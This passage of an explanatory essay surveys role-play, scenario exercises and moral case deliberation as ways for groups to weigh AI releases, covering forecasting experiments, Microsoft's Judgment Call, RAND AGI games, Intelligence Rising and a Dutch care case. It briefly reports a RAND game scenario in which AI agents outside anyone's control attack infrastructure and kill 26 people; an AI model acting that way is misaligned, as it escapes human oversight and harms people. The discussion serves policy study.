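Discussion can also move a group to a decision that its members' private opinions would not suggest. In a study by Kerr and colleagues that Armstrong summarises, about half of 117 mock jurors thought before deliberating that the defendant in a university misconduct case was guilty, but none of their six-person juries convicted. Among juries who believed their verdict would count, only one in 12 convicted.

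A later experiment with the Panalba case separates the effect of the role from that of the group, which Armstrong's original study could not do. Brief and colleagues asked 44 people to act as board members who could not attend a meeting and had to send in their votes. Of these, 39% voted to withdraw the drug, but when participants met as boards, no board withdrew it. Majority voting explains part of the difference, since a 39% minority would lose most votes. But with that much support, one would expect at least an occasional board to have a majority for withdrawal.

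### How far to trust the results

Eight or nine conflicts is a small sample, and the experiments share much of their data. Five of the eight conflicts in the 2005 paper came from the 2002 paper, which took its role-play results for four conflicts from Armstrong's earlier work. The papers are therefore closer to one growing experiment than to a series of independent ones.

The choice of conflicts could also have favoured role-play, because researchers like surprising cases and experts predict those badly. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, checked for this and found that role-play reduced errors about as much in easily predicted conflicts as in hard ones. In the one real forecast, which a newspaper published in July 1982, Armstrong correctly predicted that American football players would strike.

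The list of possible decisions made the task easier than it would be in practice. Most of the conflicts were already over, so the researchers could make sure the list included the right answer. A company trying to predict how hospitals will respond to a new model can't do this, and its list may leave out the response that matters. Armstrong advises leaving the choice open when the options are not obvious, but someone then has to interpret what each group decided, which makes the results less clear-cut.

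Armstrong and Green are also advocates of role-play. Armstrong told Knowledge at Wharton that he had worked on forecasting since 1960 and had never seen a method produce such large improvements. He recounts that he expected reviewers to reject Green's 2002 paper, so with the editor's permission he told Green in advance that the journal would accept it if he responded reasonably to their concerns. This makes independent replication more important, although it doesn't make the numbers wrong and Armstrong disclosed it himself. He invited researchers who believed in game theory to repeat the work, but none appears to have published a replication. More recent writing relies on the same experiments. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), for example, cites work by Green, Armstrong and a colleague as evidence that role-play forecasts well.

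The advantage of role-play may also shrink as the number of parties grows. Students at Washington and Lee University have long held mock conventions to predict whom an American party will nominate for president, with players representing many states and interest groups. Armstrong could compare the conventions with opinion polls in 12 contests, and each method was right eight times. The release of an AI model can involve developers, business customers, several regulators and members of the public, so it may resemble a convention more than a pay negotiation.

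Even perfect forecasts would not show that role-players understand what other people care about. In the nurses' dispute, 16 of the 20 student groups reached the same settlement as the real parties. This suggests that much of the outcome followed from features of the situation, such as a strike that hurt both sides and a mediator waiting outside. Green scored the students on the decision, not on whether they gave the reasons that real nurses had. A group that hears a convincing objection from someone playing a patient should therefore ask real patients whether they share it.

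### Judgment Call, a role-play for technology teams

Few product teams will stage ten negotiations before a release. Microsoft designed a shorter exercise, the card game Judgment Call. *Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019) presents it as a way to bring out ethical concerns about technology. The team picks a product or an invented scenario and lists the people it affects. UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game* divides these people into direct stakeholders, indirect stakeholders and those the product excludes.

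Each player then draws cards that specify a stakeholder, a rating and one of Microsoft's principles for AI, such as fairness or privacy, and writes a product review to match. For a system that screens job applications, a player might have to write a poor review about fairness as an applicant who never got an interview. Under IoF2020's *Game Rules*, written for a game with the same kinds of cards, players collect and reshuffle the reviews before reading them, which makes it harder to tell who wrote what. The group then discusses recurring problems and looks for solutions. Each of the four main stages takes 10 to 15 minutes.

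Players write their reviews alone, and no one replies in character. This makes the game closer to imagining a role than to the interactive role-play in the forecasting experiments, so the results of those experiments are not evidence that the game works. A team could add interaction by keeping players in role after the reading and having them negotiate the terms of the release.

There is little direct evidence on the game. Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, tested a digital version with 45 science and engineering students, who played in groups of three alongside AI players. The students' ratings of their own ethical sensitivity rose sharply. The students mostly credited listing stakeholders and writing reviews, the stages that had most challenged their usual way of thinking. But there was no control group, and people who have just spent an hour on ethics may rate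 themselves higher whatever the exercise. The study also didn't test whether the students would design or release anything differently.

Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* describes the game as a way to exercise the "moral imagination", not a replacement for user research. A later version of Microsoft's guidance for developers drops the game but keeps a related exercise on possible harms.

### Caricature, performance and distress

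Players given a one-page brief have to invent most of the person's character, and they may rely on stereotypes. Cards that give only a stakeholder, a principle and a rating leave even more to invent. One remedy is to have the people portrayed check the material. Green showed his description of the pay dispute to the nurses' principal negotiator, who thought it fair and accurate, and some of the union team role-played the dispute themselves. For the case about the employee's pay grade, he interviewed the three main people involved and had them comment on drafts.

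Players also adjust their behaviour to whoever is watching. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) observed 16 people from three company teams and an activist group playing a related game about what could go wrong with AI products. One of the researchers had helped create the game. Employees found it easier to speak freely than in ordinary meetings, partly because most of them were playing without their managers. One employee brought up worker exploitation and the surveillance software on company laptops, but said she would not do so in front of managers. Social pressure can also make people more critical. A member of the activist group said she would have been sillier with less critical players.

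The invented setting that makes people talk more freely also makes it easier to ignore what they say. Widder and colleagues concluded that such games were unlikely to change products directly, though they might help employees find colleagues who share their concerns. An organiser who wants the exercise to affect a release can agree beforehand who will receive the objections and who must answer them. Players also need to know beforehand whether their names will be attached to what they say.

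Some roles are upsetting to play. Armstrong cites Philip Zimbardo's simulated prison, which ended early for fear that a "jailer" would harm a "prisoner", and a role-play in which smokers played patients and reacted emotionally. The smokers also smoked less for a long time afterwards, so a strong reaction isn't always a bad result. But employees did not necessarily agree, when they took the job, to play the victim of their own product in front of colleagues. In Green's role-play of a nurses' dispute, one person withdrew because he was unhappy about playing a real individual, and Green changed the names. Organisers can change names from the start, and let anyone swap roles or stop without giving a reason.

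## How do scenario exercises work, and what have those on AI found?

Role-play tests how parties respond to one another. A scenario exercise adds events that none of them controls, such as an accident, a leak or a rival's announcement, and the group works out what it would do next. Exercises on AI in 2025 and 2026 brought out disagreements, including one over whether unsafe AI is a greater danger than a Chinese lead in AI. The exercises are much weaker evidence of what would happen in practice, because the same people usually wrote the scenario, ran the session and summarised the results. Most of them also rehearsed the response to a crisis, whereas a release committee has to make its decision before a crisis occurs.

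### Building an exercise

Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to let clinics use an AI system that ranks patients by urgency. The organiser of a scenario exercise starts by writing down that decision and the options still open, such as allowing the system in all clinics, in ten, or in none for now. Participants should have to pick one of these options, because a discussion about the future of medicine that didn't require a choice would not help the ministry much.

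The scenario sets out the situation in which players must decide. The ministry's might open with good results from two city hospitals, no results from rural clinics and a newspaper campaign about waiting times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND games set 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume that technology and politics are otherwise much as they are now, so they don't have to argue about what else might change.

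Each player then gets a role. RAND asks for light role-play, in which players represent the interests of their post but need not feel bound by them or imitate anyone who has held it. The facilitator can have a role too. In the games Smith and colleagues describe, the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs a meeting of senior officials who must advise the US president.

Between turns, the organiser introduces new information. The ministry's players might learn that the system put a rural stroke patient at the back of the queue. If everyone who wanted a full launch now wants to stop it, they had probably assumed that the system would work as well in the countryside as in the city.

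Players also have to commit themselves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI. Each team may take only two policy actions a turn and has to choose them before it learns what the other teams are doing, which makes players set priorities.

A notetaker records the discussion. RAND's notetakers also record needs that players implied but didn't state. This captures more needs, but it mixes the players' views with the notetaker's. Organisers can reduce this problem by having every player write down a choice and the main reason for it before anyone summarises.

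In the debrief, players go back over their early decisions knowing what happened next. Some RAND groups also backcast, which means working backwards from the crisis to what someone could have done to prevent or soften it. For the ministry, that would mean returning to the launch decision.

### How much detail to fix in advance

RAND's two-hour games require no preparation from the players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say a full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year or longer to plan, and they recommend weighing that time against the detail an organiser needs.

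How much detail a scenario needs depends on the purpose of the exercise. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on AI and disease monitoring in which parts of one scenario were left open. Groups sometimes lost time debating what to focus on, but these discussions also produced their most original ideas. Batalis and colleagues suggest open scenarios for collecting a wide range of ideas. They recommend tighter ones for testing a particular plan or comparing groups, since everyone then starts from the same facts.

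In an exercise about a deployment decision, it makes sense for the organiser to set in advance what the product does, what the tests have found and what the decision-makers have the power to do. Otherwise players can escape a hard choice by assuming that engineers will soon fix the problem. The organiser can leave open how users, competitors and the press react, because organisers are most likely to guess these reactions wrong.

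Players from different fields also need some common background. Conversations in the workshop occasionally wandered or stayed abstract when players lacked it. Players who share that background will still notice different things. In the pilots behind *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, participants with legal training quickly turned to privacy and discrimination, while many AI researchers and engineers began with technical robustness and safety.

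### When moral standards change too

A crisis scenario relies on standards the players already share. None of them thinks a blackout is good, so they argue about what to do. But a technology that spreads widely may also change what people think is good. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses* illustrates such a shift with the example of a host in the 1960s who offered a guest a cigarette out of good manners and care. Today the same care might be a reason not to offer one.

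Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, distinguishes between the hard and soft impacts of a technology. Hard impacts are measurable, have an identifiable cause, and are widely accepted as harms. Soft impacts are changes in relationships, values and norms. On his account, a new technology disturbs a moral habit, people begin to argue about it, and a new habit may eventually form. When the contraceptive pill reached the Netherlands, religious authorities warned that it would undermine sexual morals. The pill did help change sexual morality, but Swierstra expects that most of his readers will not regard the change as corruption. The authorities forecast the change well, but whether it was a harm depends on whose standards one uses.

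*Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (Boenink, Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding, 2011) proposed techno-moral scenarios, in which technology and morality influence each other over time. According to a project page from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, ordinary scenarios usually start from technologists' assessments and treat moral questions haphazardly, and they leave out disputes and assume that people's moral beliefs will stay the same.

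*Assessing the Sociocultural Impacts of Emerging Molecular Technologies for the Early Diagnosis* (Boenink, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2011) shows how to build such a scenario for tests that could detect Alzheimer's disease early.

1. The researchers trace how the idea of the disease has changed. Doctors long reserved the diagnosis for younger patients, and the number of people who received it rose steeply after they dropped the age criterion in the 1970s. An early test could move the line between disease and normal ageing again.
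2. They write several stories about how society might then treat older people.
3. Patients, families, doctors, companies, insurers and policymakers discuss the stories. One question for them is whether an early diagnosis is worth having when there is no cure.

For *Constructing future scenarios as a tool to foster responsible research and innovation* (2018), Betten, Rerimassie and colleagues had seven student teams in synthetic biology use two formats. In an application scenario, students worked out how their invention might come into use in today's world. In a techno-moral vignette, they wrote fiction about a world where the invention was already common and looked for value conflicts there. The researchers observed the students and interviewed 12 of them. This is a reasonable way to learn what the students got out of the exercise, but it cannot show that the exercise changed their designs.

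Techno-moral scenarios also featured in the Dutch public debate on nanotechnology in 2010, as vignettes and video clips, according to *Examining the ethical and social issues of health technology design*. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) applies the approach to AI agents in medicine. It acknowledges that this is speculative but argues that moral change follows patterns, even if nobody can predict the details. *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023) describes workshops in which Google has used techno-moral scenarios set five or ten years ahead with its engineers.

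Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI companion for lonely people. A supporter could write a scenario in which confiding in a machine has become as ordinary as keeping a diary. An opponent might accept every event in the story and reply that getting used to it is the harm. This would reveal a value conflict that a crisis scenario about data leaks would miss. The scenario cannot settle whose standards should count, and its writer chooses how moral standards change. A group should therefore read at least two scenarios in which those standards change in different directions.

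### One capability, from benefit to misuse to implementation

The workshop by Batalis and colleagues is unusual because participants followed one imaginary AI capability from its benefits through its possible misuse to its implementation. It used "violet teaming", which combines two security practices, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and blue teaming (working out defences). Violet teaming also considers the laws, organisations and people around the system. Others had proposed it in 2023, but Batalis and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to put it into practice.

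The capability was for biosurveillance, the continuous monitoring of samples from people and the environment for organisms that cause disease. Each group chose a capability in the first session and kept it for the rest of the workshop.

| Session | Participants' role | Their task |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Advisory committee to the US Department of Defense | Choose the AI capabilities that would help biosurveillance most |
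| Misuse | A well-resourced group that wants to cause harm | Decide whether the capability would help enough to be worth acquiring |
| Implementation | Government programme managers | Plan how to introduce it, with safeguards against the misuse they had found |

A session began with a review of the scenario. Groups of four or five then talked for about an hour, and a facilitator led a short debrief. The organisers tried to give every group at least one expert in each of four areas: biosurveillance, the technology, policy or implementation, and security.

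In several cases, a later session led a group to revise or reorder its earlier proposals. The policy experts pointed out that one promising proposal needed legal authority the agency in the scenario didn't have, and the group changed the plan to something the agency could do.

Groups in the misuse session also concluded that, in this scenario, interference with the monitoring system was a more realistic concern than the creation of weapons, for which the capability would be of little use. Public debate at the time focused on the fear that biological AI tools would help people create weapons. One group's safeguard was for staff to telephone the laboratory and confirm any result with serious consequences. The group thought of this only after looking beyond the software to how people would use it.

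Batalis and colleagues believe that the order of the sessions made people more candid. Participants knew from the start that they would have a chance to fix any problems they found, so naming a problem did not amount to attacking the project. This explanation is plausible, and a release committee could easily copy the order. But the workshop had no comparison group, and members of the organising committee moderated the discussions. A policy expert might have spotted the missing legal authority in an ordinary meeting, in which case the finding resulted from who was invited rather than from the three sessions.

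The order also has a drawback, because by the last session participants were working out how to introduce the capability, and the option of dropping it had largely disappeared. Batalis and colleagues recommend the method for technologies that are clearly in demand regardless of the risks. A group that disagrees about whether to release something at all would need a version in which withholding it remained an option throughout.

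### RAND's crisis games and the European exercises

RAND has run hundreds of games about advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which by one common definition could do any intellectual task at least as well as a human. RAND had already used the format for an imaginary crisis in its *Strategic Information Warfare*. Typically, 10 to 16 people play for two hours, facing a crisis in the first turn that gets worse or takes an unexpected direction in the second.

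In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which four groups played in 2025, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Some players suspected China and wanted to prepare for conflict with it. Others suspected an AI system acting on its own and wanted China's help to contain it. Players thought doing both would be very difficult. Until they learned in the second turn that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, they looked for measures that made sense whoever was behind the attack, such as better protection for critical infrastructure. People who disagree about a release could likewise look for safeguards they would all want whichever of their forecasts proved right.

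*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario, played by six groups, that divided players more sharply. China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then a leading US company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Players who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the US lead for an understanding with China.

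This disagreement was partly factual, though it looks like a value conflict. The players also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and those who expected one favoured more aggressive action. Predd and colleagues do not report whether the players would still have been split if they had agreed on that point.

Other RAND games ended in similar trade-offs. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic that starts with an AI-generated virus. Players had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress, and decide whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. In the 26 games behind RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, players feared that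 adopting AI quickly enough to keep up with China would worsen unrest at home, but that the United States would lose economic and political ground if it slowed down, and they found no way to resolve this dilemma.

Some RAND games probably appear in more than one report, so adding up the reports' totals would overstate the number of games. The 26 economic games include a business and civil society scenario. RAND also reports on 26 games across five scenarios, including one with that name, and the dates of the two sets overlap. Another RAND report covers 17 games held in Europe or with European scenarios during some of the same months.

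Three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France came closer to a deployment decision. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, asked 15 to 20 officials in each country to act as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset.

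In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and weights that anyone could download. The officials lost their influence over FlowGPT's developer. Adding such a competitor is a useful test of any plan to restrict a model, since the plan may work only while nobody else offers an equivalent.

Officials had no agreed threshold for when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating this that they could have used to respond. They had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. They also weighed whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. Proposals included restricting access to the model and simulating attacks to find weak points in critical systems.

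### Intelligence Rising

Before RAND's AI games, Intelligence Rising was among the best-documented exercises of this kind. It grew out of free-form role-plays in the late 2010s. Usually, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. All allocate resources to AI research while trying to manage its effects. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total.

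In these exercises, companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. States losing the race sometimes used force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Good endings almost always required cooperation between competitors, and pausing before the most advanced systems often prevented a catastrophe.

It is hard to know how much of this came from the players. The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, so that players would conclude progress might be quick, though they later found the faster pace had been surprisingly accurate. Facilitators also judged what happened when a team tried something the rules didn't cover, and such moves made up most of the game's decisions. The finding that races are dangerous therefore partly reflects how the three lead facilitators think races work.

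The players' backgrounds also limit the conclusions one can draw. Most were from Europe and the United States and knew more about AI than the general public, and all five conference games were held at effective altruism events, where concern about AI risk is common. Teams playing China tended to take safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States, but this is evidence of how such players imagine the Chinese government, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

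Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose most of these problems, and they had an outsider lead the discussion in which the facilitators compared their recollections. But the facilitators had completed the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games.

### Can games be evidence?

Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, distinguish three uses of games: teaching, exploring a problem, and analysis, by which they mean answering a specific question. They object that people often treat exploratory games as analysis. Organisers usually run a traditional wargame once, with nothing to compare it to, so nobody can tell which part of the scenario produced the result. When the designers also decide the outcome of players' moves, they can steer the game, in the worst case towards a result that justifies the sponsor's own programme.

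Their remedy is to run the game as an experiment. Researchers run two versions that differ in one respect, assign players to them at random and repeat both many times, as in the nuclear wargame that Reddie and Goldblum compared with a survey.

None of the AI exercises described here did this. RAND does repeat its scenarios, and if a disagreement recurs with different groups, it probably isn't due to one stubborn player. But every group in Two Moonshots heard about the Chinese programme, so we cannot tell from the games how much that news pushed players towards speeding up. Smith and colleagues made small changes to their scenario between runs, which makes the groups harder to compare.

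A scenario's design can also largely determine what players conclude. Robot Insurgency hid the attackers' identity and asked players who was responsible, and the players concluded that the government needs better ways to identify attackers. Officials in the European exercises had no reliable independent assessment of FlowGPT and concluded that governments need one. Both recommendations may well be right, but the scenarios left little room for any other conclusion. The telephone call and the missing legal authority in the violet teaming workshop are more informative because participants brought them up themselves.

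Readers also depend on the organisers' account of what happened. In the economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then reviewed the result for accuracy. A summary like this can easily leave out a minority's reasons, which a decision-maker most needs from an exercise about disagreement. The choice of players also matters. In the four Robot Insurgency games, 17 of the 50 players were current or former US government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

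Exercises about crises have a further limitation for deployment decisions, because in a crisis the harm is visible and most players want to stop it. Before a release, the harm is uncertain, the benefits are also at stake, and some of the people deciding may have spent years building the product. People who agree on how to handle an emergency may still disagree about how much risk of one to accept. An organiser could adapt the format by having players make the release decision in the first turn, respond to a crisis in the second, and reconsider the release in the third.

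Defenders of the games reply that the games are meant to find questions, not to estimate effects. Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are related. Girven, who works on RAND's games, describes them as a way to bring structured feedback into a field that is still largely speculative. This answers the complaint about missing controls well, because an experiment can only test an idea that someone has already had. It is a weaker defence when reports go on to recommend policies. RAND's report on the economic games, for instance, proposes real-time monitoring of the labour market and emergency funds that governments authorise in advance, and these proposals need support from outside the games.

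A release committee could easily test whether scenario exercises raise new questions. Its members and a similar group would first each list every question that needs an answer before the release. The committee would then spend two hours on the exercise, while the other group discussed the same material for two hours in an ordinary meeting. If the meeting added at least as many useful questions to its members' lists as the exercise did, the committee wouldn't need to write scenarios.

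## How does a structured discussion of an ethical case work?

Moral case deliberation starts from a decision that one participant has actually had to face, rather than the invented situation used in a scenario exercise. The other participants say what they would do in that person's place. In the dilemma method, its best-documented form, everyone also writes down what they would sacrifice by making their choice, which reveals conflicts that a vote would hide. Participants mostly value the sessions, and there is some evidence that a trained facilitator improves the discussion. There is much less evidence that the sessions change later decisions.

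The method comes from Dutch health care and has since spread to prisons. *Evaluation of moral case deliberation at the Dutch Health Care Inspectorate* (Seekles, Widdershoven and colleagues, 2016) describes a pilot of the method at a regulator.

### From a worry to a choice

*Addressing harm in moral case deliberation* (Spronk, Widdershoven and Alma, 2020) lists the ten steps: introduction, presentation of the case, formulation of the dilemma, clarification, analysis of values, search for alternatives, individual choice, dialogue, conclusion and evaluation. The published case of Harry shows what a group does at each step.

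Harry is 56 and has an intellectual disability. A year before the meeting, he moved to a new home while builders renovated his old one, and staff told him he would go back. He works in the garden at the new home and often helps other people, who like him for it. At the old home he had little to do, and people in the village made fun of him. The renovation is now nearly finished, and Harry keeps asking when he can return.

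Twelve care professionals and three of Harry's relatives met to discuss what to do, with a member of the institution's ethics committee as facilitator. She began by explaining the procedure, stressing confidentiality and agreeing an aim with the group. The aim affects how the facilitator divides the time. If someone has to leave with a decision, she must reserve time to make it, whereas a group that only wants to understand its differences can spend the last part comparing them.

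In the second step, Marian, Harry's personal supervisor, presented the case. The facilitator asked when she had felt the problem most strongly. Marian described a conversation in the garden three days earlier, when Harry asked about the renovation and she didn't know what to say. Picking one moment keeps the group from discussing Harry's care in general.

Marian then turned her worry into the moral question of whether the team had to keep its promise to Harry. She set out two mutually exclusive options, letting him move back (option A) or having him stay (option B), and had to name the drawback of each. If he moved back, he would have fewer chances to help people and the teasing might start again. If he stayed, she would be refusing his wish and he would keep asking.

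In the fourth step, participants asked questions of fact: how firmly Harry had expressed his wish, whether his old housemates were going back, and who made fun of him. They needed the answers because each of them would soon have to choose as if they were Marian.

### What each person cares about

In the fifth step, the group listed the people and organisations with a stake in the choice, what each valued, and what rule of action followed from those values. The facilitator wrote the results on a flipchart.

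| Perspective | Values | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| Marian, personal supervisor | Happiness; consistency; honesty | I must foster Harry's happiness; people should keep promises; I should tell Harry when the renovation is finished |
| Frederic, team member | Autonomy; well-being | We must respect Harry's wish; we must look after his development |
| Lizz, team leader | Autonomy; participation | We should follow Harry's wish; we should help him contribute to social life |
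| Harry | Independence; helpfulness | I should have a say in where I live; I should be useful to other people |
| Family | Protection; involvement; self-esteem | We have to keep Harry out of trouble; we should watch over him; nobody should harass him |
| Institution | Self-determination; support; involvement of the client's network | Clients should decide about their own lives; we should support their goals; we should involve the family |

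The column of norms matters because a word like "autonomy" doesn't specify what anyone should do. Restating Frederic's value of autonomy as a duty to respect Harry's wish makes it clear that it conflicts with his other norm, the duty to look after Harry's development. The table therefore shows conflicts between one person's norms as well as conflicts between people.

The group next looked for ways out of the dilemma. Participants suggested that Harry could live with his family, that he could go back for a month before the team evaluated the move, or that staff could stop raising the subject. Without this step the method would have a serious flaw, because the facilitator has just reduced a messy situation to two options. A committee that had to choose between releasing a product to everyone and withholding it would have the same problem.

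### Writing before talking

Everyone then individually answered five prompts in writing. Carleen, Harry's physiotherapist, and John, one of his caregivers, read out these answers, shortened here.

| Prompt | Carleen | John |
|---|---|---|
| I think it is morally right to choose... | A, Harry moves back | B, Harry stays |
| Because of... | His self-determination | His happiness, and my duty as a caregiver to promote it |
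| Despite... | His happiness | His trust in us, since we would be breaking a promise |
| How can I limit the damage? | Give him more support and go with him to meetings in the village | Admit that we can't keep the promise, and do something else he would like, such as a trip to the garden fair |
| What do I need? | The family's agreement, and money for more staff | The support of the whole team for the same option |

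Most of the group chose B, including all the relatives. If the facilitator had skipped the writing step and the relatives had spoken first, Carleen would have had to decide whether to contradict a family in front of her colleagues before working out her reasons. Because she had already written down her answer, she would at least have known if she was changing sides. John's last answer shows that the pressure was real, because his plan depended on everyone agreeing with him.

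The protection is only partial because participants know they will read their answers aloud. None of the outcome studies described below tested the writing step separately, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on research into conformity in groups.

The answers to the "despite" prompt showed that both sides saw value in the option they rejected. Carleen, who chose A, also cared about Harry's happiness, and most of those who chose B thought they were overriding his self-determination. They disagreed about which loss was worse. A vote would have recorded only a majority for B and a minority for A, as if one side cared only about his happiness and the other only about his freedom.

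The "because" prompt exposed what Xiromeriti calls spurious unanimity. The relatives wanted Harry to stay so that nobody would bully him. Some staff wanted him to stay so that he could take part in society. Both reasons support his staying, but they could lead to disagreement over later decisions. If Harry asked to join a club in town, a relative who put protection first might refuse, while a staff member who put participation first would want to help him sign up.

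In answering the remaining prompts, participants say what their position depends on. Carleen's choice of option A depended on money for more staff, so a manager without that money would know that her version of the option was not available.

The method requires naming the harm in each choice, both when the group formulates the dilemma and when people choose. Spronk and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced facilitators about this practice. The researchers take their idea of harm from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who separates the question of which option is best from the question of what a person has to give up whichever option they take. Several facilitators thought that naming harm helped participants stop looking for a solution that hurts nobody. One participant had assumed she could cope with her decision until the group listed its drawbacks.

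The facilitators also saw disadvantages. One, who used another method, thought that asking for all the terrible consequences would magnify people's pain. Another sometimes wanted to ask for the greatest benefit of each option instead. A third pointed out that the harm may be invisible during the session. For example, when a fertility clinic refuses treatment, nobody in the room sees the couple who remain childless. The same is true of a decision to withhold a product, whose potential users may never know what they missed.

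### How the question changed

In the eighth step, the group compared its answers. The facilitator asked Carleen what self-determination meant in Harry's case, and she said that people should be able to make choices even if they seem wrong to others. She gave weight to how firmly Harry held to his wish. John replied that Harry persisted because he believed people should keep their promises. On John's reading, Harry cared less about choosing his own home than about staff keeping their word.

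Others recognised this, and the group redescribed its dilemma. It had first set self-determination against happiness and participation, but now thought the value in conflict with those two was trustworthiness.

The change mattered because the two values call for different remedies. A trip to the garden fair does little for Harry if keeping him where he is overrides his self-determination, but if the problem is trust, someone can respond by taking responsibility for the broken promise. In the ninth step the group decided that Harry would stay, and the team leader proposed asking the caregiver who had made the promise to explain to him that it had been premature. If that didn't work, the group would meet again.

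The meeting ended with an evaluation. Participants said they understood the dilemma better and saw how they could take Harry seriously without doing what he asked. The relatives were satisfied that the team had listened to their worries.

### Did the group understand Harry?

The organisers judged that Harry could not attend because of his disability, and his relatives came to represent his view as well as their own. His absence is a weakness in the case, because the conclusion depends on a claim about what he meant.

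John's reading was plausible. Marian had reported at the start that Harry kept insisting on his return because staff had promised it. But when the group filled in Harry's row of the table, it listed independence and helpfulness, and put the norm about keeping promises in Marian's row instead. By the group's own later account, its first attempt to speak for Harry had missed what he cared about most, which is a reason to be careful about the second attempt too.

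The new interpretation was also convenient, because most people in the room already wanted Harry to stay and it removed the strongest objection. Whether he wanted his old home or wanted people to keep their word was partly a question of fact, and he was best placed to answer it. Someone could have asked him whether he would still want to go back if the old caregiver apologised. The month's trial would also have tested the interpretation, but the group did not choose that option.

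The method offers some protection here, because the facilitator is supposed to ask whether the group has represented an absent person well enough, and the group can arrange to check afterwards. Harry's team planned to talk with him to explain a decision, but the published account ends before that conversation took place. A more cautious group would have made the decision conditional on his answer.

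Inviting the person is not always enough. *Conceptualizing the impact of moral case deliberation* (de Snoo-Trimp, van Gurp and Molewijk, 2022) describes a session in a similar institution that a client attended on behalf of his partner, who was also a client. He had trouble following the discussion and took a joke about calling in a cleaning crew literally. One caregiver thought the session had harmed him, and staff had to work hard to regain his trust. The researchers recommend assessing beforehand whether someone can take part in such an abstract conversation, and planning how to talk with them at their level.

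### What the facilitator does

The facilitator doesn't tell the group what is right, but does take an active part in the discussion. When Carleen said "self-determination", the facilitator asked what it meant in this case instead of just writing it down, and that question led to the group's main insight. A facilitator also has to notice when one person dominates, when the group has forgotten a stakeholder, and when participants have started arguing to win instead of examining one another's reasons.

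Facilitators in the study by de Snoo-Trimp and colleagues said it was particularly difficult to find a dilemma that gets to the heart of the problem and to keep enough time for making practical plans. Some wanted to stay in touch with the team after the session, while others thought following up was the team's own job. An organiser should decide beforehand who will follow up, or nobody may do it.

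Participants' expectations also matter. Most came with an open mind, but a few thought the issue was already settled, treated the session as an assessment of what they had done, and were less willing to consider alternatives. A product manager might easily react the same way if the session is about their past choices.

### Other ways to discuss a case

Some facilitators prefer a Socratic dialogue, which Spronk and colleagues note does not start from a dilemma. The group typically begins with a general question, such as when it is acceptable to break a promise, and examines one participant's experience to find out what the judgements in it were based on. This suits a team that wants to clarify a principle it keeps using, but is less suitable when someone has to make a decision within days.

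The Konstanz Method of Dilemma Discussion is closer to a debate. The psychologist Georg Lind designed it to teach people to handle moral conflict by reflection and discussion. As Lind (2019) explains in *Discussion Theater*, the leader tells a short story in which an invented person makes a difficult decision. Participants think quietly about whether the story contains a problem and what it is, then compare their impressions, which often differ widely. They vote on whether the person decided rightly, and the two camps sit facing each other and try to persuade each other.

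The teacher stays out of the argument. Each speaker calls on someone from the opposing side to speak next. Participants may say anything they like about the issue but may not judge people. After about half an hour, each side nominates the other side's best argument for an "Argument Oscar", and everyone votes again.

Few people change their vote, but participants learn from the nominations that their arguments made more of an impression than they had thought, and that some opponents were less committed than they seemed. This step would be easy to add to the dilemma method. If most supporters of a decision pick the same objection as the best one, the decision-maker knows which objection to answer first. It is also useful to know if someone can't name any good argument on the other side.

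Discussing an invented story avoids judging anyone's conduct, but nobody has to act on the result. Dividing participants into opposing sides brings out arguments quickly, but it would have left Carleen with few allies and encouraged John to defend his position when he might have reconsidered it.

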